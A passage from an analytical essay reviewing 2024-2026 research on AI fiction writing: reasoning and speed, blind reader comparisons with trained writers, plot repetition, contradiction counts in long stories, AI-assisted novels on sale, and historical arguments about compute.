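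The most dramatic result came from DeepSeek's R1 model, which answered each question five times. When the questions included five distracting statements, its shortest answers were right about 70 per cent of the time and its longest about 30 per cent. But R1 determined the lengths itself, so confusion may have caused the long reasoning rather than resulted from it. Its accuracy did not drop this way when the researchers set the length.

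Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures. On ordinary arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning, and on logic puzzles, some models improved when asked to think for longer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may not make the same mistakes. Still, a similar problem could affect novels, because most of the thousands of details in a manuscript are irrelevant to any one plot decision.

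More reasoning also does little to replace missing knowledge. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning did not reliably improve answers to factual questions. A model that has never learned how a coroner's inquest works can't discover it by thinking longer, though it might be able to look it up.

### Extra thinking on writing tasks

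Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Write*, compared models with and without a reasoning stage on writing and mathematics. WritingBench is a set of writing tasks that an AI judge marks, and AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students. Both scores below are out of 100:

| Models compared | WritingBench, without and with reasoning | AIME 2025, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
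| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 71.2 and 71.8 | 20.9 and 67.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, two versions | 78.2 and 79.1 | 24.6 and 73.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 and DeepSeek R1 | 78.8 and 79.0 | 43.9 and 87.5 |

Only the first row compares the same model with and without reasoning. Reasoning closed 59 per cent of the gap between Qwen3-8B's score and full marks in mathematics, but only 2 per cent of the gap in writing. The writing scores started higher and had less room to rise, but that explains little of the difference.

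The models seem to have used the time differently. When they did mathematics, they often checked an answer or abandoned an approach that wasn't working, but when they wrote, they mostly made plans and rarely checked or reconsidered them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-8B to find and fix faults in its drafts. They first gave it 3,000 examples in which criticism from a second model had led to a better draft, then used *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that rewards better outputs. The model's WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 83.8.

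Much of that rise came from training in general. The same model reached 80.2 with reinforcement learning and ordinary distillation (learning from another model's output), so training the model to revise may account for only three or four of the 12 points.

Two experiments from 2025 found larger benefits from reasoning. In *ACE-RL*, a very small model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 64.4 on WritingBench without reasoning and 69.3 with it. After training for long-form writing, the model scored 76.9 without reasoning and 79.9 with it, so training helped far more than reasoning did.

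In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model to write texts of up to 14,000 tokens, or about 10,000 words. One copy planned and reflected before writing, and the other began writing immediately. The planning copy was worse at first, because it had to learn how to use the planning stage. By the end it had an Elo rating of about 1,200, compared with about 700 for the other. With a gap that large, the higher-rated side should win about 95 per cent of the time.

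That gap probably exaggerates the improvement. Qwen2.5-72B compared the texts, and the system that rewarded good writing during training was built on the same model. The planning copy's writing may therefore have improved more by Qwen2.5-72B's ratings than it would by people's. When Wu and colleagues first trained the model on another 30 billion tokens of books, reports and papers, its rating rose to about 1,400, so knowledge helped as well as planning.

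AI judges gave all the scores in these three studies, and even Wu and colleagues' longest texts are only about a tenth as long as a novel. The studies suggest that extra thinking improves writing mainly when a model has learned to use the time well. Similarly, revision seems to help people mainly when they have learned to do it well.

### The same model on a faster host

Companies that run language models for customers, known as hosts, can run the same model on different chips, and so at different speeds. This natural experiment separates speed from ability, which comparisons between people can't do.

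At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the computer running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters and the text so far, not on the time since the last token. A faster computer therefore produces text from the same distribution. Two runs will differ because the choice is random, but even with many drafts, readers could not tell from their quality which computer had produced them.

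This assumes that both hosts run the model the same way. A host may store the parameters less precisely or substitute a smaller model to save money or time, and the writing could get worse for reasons other than speed.

A faster host improves the writing only if someone uses the saved time for more work. Suppose one host runs at 75 tokens a second and another at 1,500, the rate in the Cerebras test. The slow host writes a 133,000-token draft in about 30 minutes. The fast one takes 89 seconds, so it could write 20 drafts in the same 30 minutes. On the bell-curve model above, choosing the best of 20 gains about 0.6 standard deviations with the poor judge and 1.7 with the good one. The fast host could instead write one draft and use the other 2.5 million tokens to plan, criticise and revise it.

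*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* suggests a similar use of speed, in which ten copies of a small, fast model each produce a result and one more picks the best. The author guesses that together they might equal a model ten times bigger, but warns that the benefit disappears if the results are too similar.

### Research agents with more time

In *RE-Bench* (2024), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared people and AI agents given different amounts of time to work. An agent here is a language model that can run programs and act on the results. The test had seven AI research engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster on a GPU, and 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them.

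With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times faster than people, but they gained less from additional time.

The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, so the result partly compares the best of several tries. Four experts are likely to try different approaches, while repeated runs of one agent may be much more alike. RE-Bench also scored solutions automatically, which made it easy to pick the best one.

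Agents have improved a great deal since then. METR now measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put it at at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considered its tasks too short to measure anything longer reliably.

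The time horizon doesn't measure how much an agent gains from extra hours, so we can't use it to work out how long people would now need to overtake agents on RE-Bench, or whether they still would. But the eight-hour crossover from 2024 is probably out of date for such technical work. It was never good evidence about fiction, because an agent can't use an automatic score to check whether its latest revision has improved a novel.

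## How well AI systems write long fiction

Fiction can't be scored by a simple formula, so a person or a model has to judge it. Expert readers are expensive and may share the tastes they were taught in their courses. Ordinary readers are cheaper but often disagree with one another. Sales show what people will pay for, but they depend on price and marketing as well as the writing. A language model can judge a whole novel in minutes, but it may miss mistakes or favour prose like its own. By late 2026, people had compared many short passages in careful blind experiments, but studies of novel-length texts relied mostly on AI judges.

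### Trained writers against language models

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared language models with 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. For each of 50 authors, three of the writers each wrote a passage, using 20 sample extracts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. They earned $75 a passage and had no time limit.

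The models worked under two conditions. In the first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the people. In the second, the researchers *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on the complete works of one author at a time. They cut the books into extracts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained the model to turn each description back into the author's text. They did this for 30 living authors and left out the extracts they had based the test on.

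Readers then compared an unlabelled human passage with an unlabelled AI passage and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the one closer to it in style. The readers were the 28 writers, who served as expert judges but never judged their own work, and 516 general readers with college degrees. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

| Model and question | Trained writers: odds ratio, share choosing AI | General readers: odds ratio, share choosing AI |
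|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, quality | 0.13, 27% | 1.82, 57% |
| Instructions only, style | 0.16, 29% | 1.06, 51% |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87, 58% | 5.42, 70% |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16, 74% | 16.65, 80% |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each one divides the odds that a reader picks the AI passage by the odds that a reader picks the human one. If *p* is the share choosing AI, then

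$$\text{odds ratio} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

A ratio of 8.16 therefore means that readers chose the AI passage about three times out of four. The paper gives the percentages for the fine-tuned models, and the others are calculated from the formula. Trained writers preferred the fine-tuned model on quality by a small margin, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 52 to 63 per cent.

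*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports larger majorities from the same research. Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7 per cent of cases when the models had only instructions, and the AI passage in 62 per cent after fine-tuning. These figures match 124 of 150 pairs and 56 of 90, so they are probably based on the majority verdict of the three experts who read each pair.

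The reversal is good evidence that speed was not what the models lacked. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters but leaves its layers essentially unchanged, so the model takes about the same number of steps for each token. The fine-tuned GPT-4o had no faster hardware and no extra time to think, but it had learned from better examples. It did not need many of them. The median cost was $81 per author, including $3 for writing 100,000 words, which corresponds to about three million tokens of training at $25 per million. Training on more of an author's text did not produce better imitations.

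The first condition also pools three models and covers 20 more authors than the second. The task suited the fine-tuned model, which had trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers had 20 extracts. A writer might do better after reading all the books, or when writing in their own voice. The models date from 2024, so the poor result with instructions alone is weak evidence of how a newer model would do with the same instructions.

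Fine-tuning mainly removed a recognisable AI style. Pangram, a program that tries to detect AI writing, flagged 97 per cent of the passages from the first condition as AI-written, but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. In the first condition, trained writers were less likely to choose the passages that Pangram rated most likely to be AI-written, partly because those passages contained more clichés. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer explained a significant part of their choices.

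### Expert taste and popular taste

General readers liked the AI passages more than trained writers did in every row of the table, but the general readers hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, they scored between 0.08 and 0.26, while the trained writers scored between 0.41 and 0.67. With so little agreement, a 57 per cent majority of general readers is a poor guide to what any one of them would choose.

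Chakrabarty and Dhillon also looked at the reasons readers gave. General readers mostly praised a passage for being clear, well organised or easy to follow. Experts discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and what particular images or sentences contributed. Both groups' judgments matter. Books have to please general readers, who make up most of the people who buy them, but a model trained to please them may learn to write smoothly without learning much else.

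In a blind New York Times quiz cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. With a sample that large, chance is an unlikely explanation, though people who take such quizzes are not a random selection of readers. They also read passages of only 450 words, which are too short to test whether the writing would hold their interest over a longer work.

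### Stories that resemble one another

An AI story may seem less original when read alongside others by the same model. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening of Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!", in which a man who is lost asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 endings resembled this. In 50, the policeman tells the man to take the second street on the left, in 18 the second on the right, and 16 use a bakery as a landmark.

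To measure this kind of repetition, Xu and colleagues divided stories into segments and had a model write alternative continuations from different points. Let $p_{i,j}$ be the share of continuations, written from only the first *j* segments, that contain an event like the one in segment *i*. The uniqueness of that segment is

$$SG_i = \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j \log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda^j}$$

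where λ is less than 1, so that an event counts as especially predictable if the model already produces it early in the story. An event that appears in half of all continuations scores 0.7 and one that appears in a hundredth scores 4.6. Across 100 stories, those by GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-3 often reused the same combinations of events, while the models rarely reproduced events from human stories.

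The method is somewhat unfair to the models, because a model's story is bound to resemble other continuations by that model. If 100 people had continued Kafka's story, most would probably have made the policeman helpful too. But this bias can't explain all the repetition, because the two models also repeated each other's plots, and it seems very unlikely that half of all people would choose the second street on the left.

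In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues found similar repetition on a larger scale. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 responses to each request, and presented detailed results for 25 models. A program converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity between lists, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. Responses by different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, while unrelated responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

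Those numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. They measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas and found that 20 to 32 per cent still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. But neither study included a comparable group of people answering the same requests.

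In their rebuttal, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. They chose time because the earlier study had used it, and it turned out to be one of the least varied of their 12 topics. The remaining answers included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, so the models could produce other ideas. Rewording the request reliably made responses more varied, with no change to the model.

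Faster processing helps less when a model's writing is repetitive. If a model compares time to a river four times out of five, running it ten times faster mostly produces the same comparison more quickly. A varied set of requests may therefore be more useful than a larger number of identical ones.

AI fiction also differs from human fiction in plot. *StoryScope* (2026) analysed 61,608 stories and identified the AI-written ones from narrative features alone, scoring 93.2 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. AI stories were more likely to state their themes openly, explain every cause and tell events in order. Human stories varied more in structure. To remove these patterns, a writer would have to rebuild the plot rather than change a few words. The patterns are not necessarily faults, since many good stories have a clear theme and tell events in order.

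### Counting contradictions

Longer stories can fail in ways that shorter ones don't. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 requests for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An AI judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, looked for 19 types of mistake and had to quote the text that showed each mistake it found. In one of the paper's examples, a Victorian lady takes out an iPhone. In another, a painfully shy schoolgirl suddenly tells the whole class that she is the most amazing student there.

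Models most often got facts and timelines wrong. Errors rose roughly in line with a story's length and tended to appear around the middle. They were more common in passages where the model's next-token predictions were less certain. GPT-5 made the fewest errors, at 0.113 per 10,000 words, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.305 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.520.

GPT-5's figure is hard to believe, because if the rate stayed the same at greater length, a 90,000-word novel would contain only about one contradiction. A later study, Wan and Chen's *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), used the same benchmark with a different AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Counting errors in the same way, this judge found five or six per 10,000 words in stories that two newer models had written in one go, about 50 times GPT-5's rate. The newer models are very unlikely to be 50 times worse,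 which suggests that the earlier judge, o4-mini, missed most of GPT-5's contradictions. Such scores may show which of several systems makes fewer mistakes when the same judge reads them all, but not how many mistakes a novel contains.

AI judges also become less thorough as a text gets longer. When Wan and Chen had the judge read whole stories, the reported error rate for an early version of their system fell by about 40 per cent between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about another 40 per cent between 50,000 and 100,000, because the judge had stopped listing all the errors, not because the writing had improved. Wan and Chen therefore asked it to check roughly the last 10,000 words against everything before them and report only contradictions that appear in those words. When they planted obvious contradictions as a test, the judge caught them as reliably in long stories as in short ones.

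### Keeping notes on a long story

Wan and Chen's own system, NSTAgent, shows how software can help a model write at novel length without retraining it. The model first plans a premise and an outline of every chapter. It then writes one chapter at a time from the outline and three sets of notes:

- a description of each character's present situation, including where they are, what they want and what they know
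- past events that may matter later and are not in the outline
- unfinished business, such as a planted clue or a promised confrontation

The instructions for each chapter don't include the earlier chapters, but the model can search or reread them. It must keep each chapter within 20 per cent of a target length, and it can correct factual errors in earlier chapters. After finishing a chapter, it updates the notes. A missing key, for example, stays on the list of unresolved plot points until the model has explained in the story where it went.

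Wan and Chen compared this with a simpler method in which the model writes a summary of the story so far and rewrites the summary after every chapter. Both methods used the same outlines. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the results, rating the quality of the writing out of 10:

| Model and story length | Contradictions per 10,000 words, summary and notes | Writing quality, summary and notes |
|---|---|---|
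| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 10,000 words | 9.2 and 6.4 | 8.9 and 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 100,000 words | 11.8 and 7.2 | 9.0 and 9.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 10,000 words | 6.7 and 6.8 | 9.2 and 9.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 100,000 words | 9.4 and 7.2 | 9.1 and 9.2 |

The notes made little difference to GPT-5.6 Luna on short stories, probably because a summary can hold most of what matters in 10,000 words. They helped both models at 100,000 words, where a detail that seems trivial in chapter 2 may drop out of the summary long before it matters in chapter 30.

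Seven contradictions per 10,000 words would still mean about 70 in a 100,000-word novel. Wan and Chen did not run their judge on published human novels, so it is hard to say whether 70 is a lot. Human novelists also make mistakes like accidentally changing a character's eye colour, and copy-editors catch many of them before publication.

The notes worked without making the model write more. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 100,000-word story took about 950,000 output tokens with notes, including the model's reasoning, compared with 1.7 million with the summary method. The model read more with notes, 7.5 million input tokens against 2.3 million, though the host could reuse earlier processing for more than half of the 7.5 million. Both methods cost between $1.30 and $1.40 a story.

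In stories of 20,000 words, the full system made 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words. Without its notes, it made 9.4 and left more plot threads unfinished, even though the model searched or reread earlier chapters 53 times per story instead of 31. The extra rereading didn't make up for the lack of organised notes, probably because a writer has to suspect a problem before looking for it. Without the ability to look back or make corrections, the system made 9.8 contradictions per 10,000 words.

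Total work on its own was a poor guide to quality. An older system called DOME, which builds a database of people, objects and relationships, needed about 3,500 calls to the model for a 10,000-word story. It produced 18 times as many tokens as simply asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash for the whole story, but its stories had 80 per cent more contradictions and scored 4.9 for quality instead of 8.7. NSTAgent used about five times as many tokens as the direct method and reduced contradictions by nearly a third. (Wan and Chen tested DOME on only 20 requests because it was so expensive.)

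Other systems organise their notes differently. *CreAgentive* (2025) uses one program to retrieve relevant events and emotional memories before each chapter, and another to identify later developments the chapter should set up. *ConWriter* (2026) also tracks the state of the story to prevent contradictions, though the test covered only 20 stories.

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) addresses a subtler mistake, in which characters can know too much because the notes record only what is true in the story. In one example, the notes give a book's new location, so a character called Leo walks straight to it. The paper's system, NarraWorld, therefore keeps the facts of the story separate from what each character believes. Detective novels and most comedies of misunderstanding depend on this distinction.

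None of this makes a dull chapter interesting. NSTAgent fixes its outline before writing the first chapter and allows later corrections only for errors of fact or continuity, so it cannot add a twist in chapter 3, such as the heroine's sister having lied, and rework the rest of the plot around it. The quality scores also barely distinguish a competent story from an excellent one, since nearly all scores for stories of 20,000 to 100,000 words fall between 9.0 and 9.2. Wan and Chen acknowledge that DeepSeek-V4-Pro may favour stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a related model. They did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which might make fewer mistakes with either method.

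### AI-assisted novels on sale

Some authors have used the speed of language models to publish large numbers of books. The best known is a South African writer who uses the pen name Coral Hart. The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* reports that she has published more than 370 books with AI since February 2025, or about one every 40 hours. The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots* reports that one of her programs generated a complete novel in about 45 minutes during an interview with the New York Times.

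Hart chooses the concept and style, describes the characters and outlines the chapters. An AI system then writes a draft, which she says is generally not good. The draft goes through several rounds of AI editing to fix flat middles, dropped plot threads and characters whose eye colour has changed. A human proofreader then rewrites some passages and removes any remaining signs of AI. Hart says the models have improved a great deal since 2025. At first they could write only a paragraph at a time, and now they can draft a whole book in one sequence.

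She also describes weaknesses that a better memory would not fix. The models struggle with slow-burning romantic tension because they tend to go straight to the love scene. They also fall back on stock phrases, such as hammering hearts and couples "tangled in the sheets". These are one author's impressions, but she has probably read more AI-written romance than most researchers have.

Hart says she has sold more than a million copies. iAfrica's *South African Author Says She Has Published 370 AI-Assisted Novels* warns that nobody has independently verified her figures. A million copies of 370 books would average about 2,700 each. The New York Times had earlier reported about 50,000 sales from more than 200 novels, an average of at most 250 each. A writer who can publish every two days may earn a good living from books that each sell few copies, so her total sales are weak evidence of quality.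 Aftermath, a news site critical of her methods, notes that most of her books on the reader-review site Goodreads have only one or two stars. People angry about AI may have given some of those ratings without reading the books.

Readers often do not know how an author wrote a book. Elizabeth Ann West, who co-founded a company that publishes only AI-generated novels, told the New York Times that such books sell "just fine" if the publisher hides the use of AI. Authors sometimes reveal by accident that they used AI. IBTimes UK's *AI Prompts Left in Print?* describes three published romance novels in which readers found what looked like instructions to a chatbot in 2025. One of these instructions was about rewriting a scene to imitate another author.

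The horror novel *Shy Girl*, by Mia Ballard, might have been the best evidence that readers enjoy a novel written largely by AI. Rowe reports in *'Femgore' horror novel pulled from shelves* that Hachette, a major publisher, bought the book after it succeeded as a self-published title. In March 2026, Hachette withdrew the British edition, which had sold just under 1,900 print copies, and cancelled the American one. The founder of Pangram had claimed that 78 per cent of the text appeared to be AI-generated. The book had nearly 5,000 ratings on Goodreads, averaging 3.5 out of 5 stars.

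Ballard denies using AI and says that someone she hired to edit the book may have done so. The University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) says there is still no consensus about how she wrote it. According to The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books*, the New York Times found gaps in logic and too many melodramatic adjectives. Futurism's *Novel Pulled From Shelves After Author Is Accused of Using AI* describes how glowing early reviews gave way to suspicion. If the accusation is true, a mostly AI-written novel pleased many readers and got past a major publisher's editors. But readers also noticed its faults, and the rating may include protest votes.

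Literary prizes have faced the same uncertainty. In October 2026 a novel by the Quebec author Thélyson Orélien lost its place in the competition for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary award, over claims of AI use and plagiarism. *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written with AI* (2026) reports that he later stopped gathering evidence that he had written it himself. He denies using AI in the novel but has admitted plagiarising parts of two much earlier pieces, according to *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale* (2026). His German publisher cancelled its edition, according to *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). Entangled Text, which published all three reports, sells AI writing software and so has an interest in the subject.

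Detection software cannot settle such cases. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, Pangram never mistook a human passage for AI, but it missed nearly all the passages by fine-tuned models. In November 2026 a literary agent withdrew a first novel, *Wild Horse Country*, after a publisher's Pangram scan flagged it as possibly written by AI. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) reports that the author denies this and has 11 drafts. Even a program that is usually right can be wrong about one book. Unless the author has confirmed how a novel was written, its success or failure is poor evidence of what AI can do.

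### What could mend each failure

The failures have different causes, so no one improvement is likely to mend them all:

| Failure | Most promising remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clichés and a recognisable AI style | Better training data | Fairly strong for short passages: trained writers reversed their preference after fine-tuning |
| Similar ideas and plots | More varied requests, perhaps different training | Moderate: changing the request increased variety, but nobody tested it on whole novels |
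| Contradictions | Better memory | Moderate: notes reduced them, according to an AI judge |
| Forgotten plot threads | Better memory | Moderate: more threads stayed open when Wan and Chen removed the notes |
| Characters who know too much | Separate notes on each character's beliefs | Weak: the idea is sensible, but good notes need not produce good scenes |
| Flat middles and rushed tension | A better judge, then revision | Weak: mostly Hart's experience |
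| Repeated phrases | Better training data and simple checks | Weak: fine-tuning reduced clichés in passages too short to show repetition across chapters |

The table leaves out faster hardware because the same program would drop the same plot threads on a faster machine. The time saved could go into more checking, but the comparison with DOME shows that extra work can also make a story worse.

Some faults are much easier to check for than others. A simple program can find every use of a stock phrase such as "tangled in the sheets", and a language model can check whether two descriptions of a character's eyes match. Extra work should help with these faults because each check has a fairly clear answer. Deciding whether a chapter drags is much harder, because a slow chapter may be building tension.

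Current AI judges probably do not predict readers' tastes well enough to guide the revision of a novel. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of AI responses, with 25 people assessing each item. AI judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about which response they liked, even if the responses were about equally good overall. Readers often disagree about novels, so a system that revises a book until such a judge rates it highly may remove oddities that some readers would have loved.

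### Whether the gap has closed

One could argue that the gap has closed, because trained writers, reading blind, slightly preferred a fine-tuned 2024 model's writing to that of other trained writers, and general readers clearly preferred it. Other researchers have since built software that keeps a 100,000-word story about as consistent, by an AI judge's count, as a 10,000-word one. Combining the two methods requires no new technology. Fine-tuning a model on an author's books costs around $80, and generating the novel costs a few dollars more. Stronger models than those in either experiment are now available, and people already pay to read AI-assisted novels.

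One argument for the opposite view is that the writers and models did not have to decide what should happen in the 450-word passages. The researchers told them, in instructions based on a passage by a famous author. Hart also supplies the concept, characters and chapter outlines for her books. Much of the difficulty of writing a novel is deciding what should happen and why it matters, and the studies of plot suggest that models tend to choose the same tidy events when they are not given a plot. The models in Wan and Chen's study did plan whole stories, but no human reader judged the results.

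The first case is convincing for short passages in a known style. AI systems can also produce a complete novel that some people will buy. But the evidence does not show that they can write a good one without a person planning and editing it, and the similarity of their plots is a reason to doubt that they can.

A direct test would be affordable. Reading a 100,000-word novel takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, so each reading would cost $100 at the $15 an hour that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their general readers. For about $60,000, thirty people could each read ten novels by humans and ten by AI without knowing which were which. Researchers could also record where each reader gave up on a novel.

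## Whether more hardware and better algorithms will close the gap

Many researchers expect later AI systems to overcome today's weaknesses, because computers keep getting more powerful and training methods keep improving.

Some people who expect the gap to close think hardware suffices, so that today's methods would produce good novels if run on large enough machines. In the 1976 dispute, McCarthy was closer to thinking that existing machines were powerful enough and needed only better algorithms. The most common view now is that hardware and algorithms together will close the gap. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that computing power, data and more efficient algorithms drove past progress, that growth in all three will plausibly continue at close to historical rates for five more years, and that AI will become more capable as a result.

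### Moravec's evidence from 1998

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) claimed that AI improves at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. He wrote that a robot's program could track a white line with 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), follow a complex grey patch with 10, and follow a road with 100. He put the brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, and expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. That forecast was about right, since a high-end graphics card for a home computer now performs roughly 10^14 arithmetic operations a second.

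The list alone is weak evidence, because programmers had also had more years to improve their programs by the time the faster machines arrived. Moravec's comparison between fields is better evidence. From 1960 to 1990 general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold, but most AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because research groups bought cheaper and cheaper machines. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines. Over forty years, chess programs went from playing terribly to beating the world champion. Moravec credited a few good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the programs could explore. Programs for reading text and recognising speech began to improve rapidly only in the 1990s, when the power available to AI researchers began to double every year.

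Chess suits a fast machine unusually well because the rules settle who has won. In a comment on Moravec's essay, the computer scientist Włodzisław Duch noted that the "fifth generation" AI project had emphasised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second, and that not much had come of it. He called speed one necessary condition and a proper structure another. Moravec replied that a human brain is only about a thousand times larger than a mouse's, whereas computers had been about a hundred million times too weak. That is a good reason to think those computers lacked the necessary power, but it doesn't show that power alone would be enough for human-level thinking.

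### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued more generally in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had won "by a large margin". Researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first and then stops helping. Meanwhile computation gets cheaper, and simpler methods that can use more of it overtake those programs. Many chess researchers were dismayed when deep search beat programs built on their understanding of the game. The same thing happened later in Go, and in speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on facts about words and the human vocal tract.

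Every success described in Sutton's essay came from a change of method as well as a bigger machine, although people sometimes quote the essay as if it said that hardware is enough. Sutton recommended two kinds of method, search and learning, because both keep improving as computation grows. His argument is therefore a version of the claim that more hardware and better algorithms together are enough, with advice on which algorithms to choose.

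Learning applies to fiction more easily than search does, because no program can check whether a plot works. The economist Brad DeLong, reposting Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), asked where the range of problems these methods can solve ends. Whether language models follow Sutton's advice is also debatable, because he wanted programs that "can discover like we can" and language models learn from what people have already written. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton suggested that systems learning from their own experience might overtake language models.

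Samuel Albanie, a researcher at Google DeepMind, revived both arguments at the end of 2025 in *Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025). He calls the view that capability follows computing power the "Compute Theory of Everything". He had spent months designing specialised computer vision networks by hand, and in early 2021 a simple system trained with far more computation beat them. He expects the hardware of the next few years to be far more powerful than that of 2025.

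Albanie writes that when people feed the machine more arithmetic, "it burps out better poetry". He gives no evidence about poems, and later in the essay he says that evaluating poetry takes a poet. His experience was in a field where anyone can check whether a program has labelled a photograph correctly. The blog New Savanna, in *The compute theory of everything* (2026), replied that enough computation is necessary but not sufficient, because language models are limited by their design.

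### The speed to run a model and the speed to train one

Computing power matters far more for producing a writer than for producing a book. Suppose that a PDP-10, the machine at the centre of the 1976 dispute, could do a million arithmetic operations a second and had unlimited memory. The hypothetical 49-billion-parameter model needs about 10^11 FLOP per token, so the machine would take 28 hours to write one token. For a 100,000-word draft it would need

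$$\frac{1.3 \times 10^{16}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{6}\ \text{FLOP/s}} = 1.3 \times 10^{10}\ \text{s} \approx 400\ \text{years}$$

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in June 2025 that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The PDP-10 would have needed about 630 billion years to do that many operations, more than 40 times the age of the universe.

Those two figures belong to different models. For a like-for-like comparison, assume that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, three times as much as running the model, and that the text has 15 trillion tokens:

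| Model | Time for a PDP-10 to write one draft | Time for a PDP-10 to train the model |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion parameters | 400 years | 140 billion years |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 14 years | 5 billion years |

In either case the training takes as much work as about 340 million drafts. (The table leaves out attention, which would lengthen the drafting times.)

The left-hand times support McCarthy. On a machine as slow as his, a program that now exists would take 14 years to write a novel-length draft, twice as long as Joyce spent on *Ulysses*. Limited memory might not have prevented this. The small model's parameters would fill the PDP-10's main memory about 1,400 times over, but the machine's disk channel could have read them all in 35 minutes, less than the 57 minutes of arithmetic that each token needs. Storing them would have required a great many disks. The draft would probably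 not be very good, since the small model is far weaker than the leading ones.

The right-hand times support Moravec's view. In 1976, nobody could have written those 1.7 billion parameters by hand, and no machine could have found them by training. Training automates the trial and error for which Moravec wanted faster machines, so the computation needed to find the program is now the computation needed to train it.

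In 1998 Moravec predicted that factory computers with perhaps a thousand times the power of a robot's own computer would process large sets of examples, and that the manufacturer would copy the results into each robot. His guess was close, since a company needs about 2,600 times the power of a single H100 chip running at full speed to do 2 × 10^25 FLOP in three months.

Training mostly needs throughput, because thousands of chips can work on different examples at once. Raw speed in the strict sense is therefore a smaller part of the requirement than the figure of 630 billion years suggests, although *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, warns that some of the computation must still run in order.

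### How quickly models are improving

Epoch's Capabilities Index puts many tests on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that model *m* gets the following score on test *b*:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

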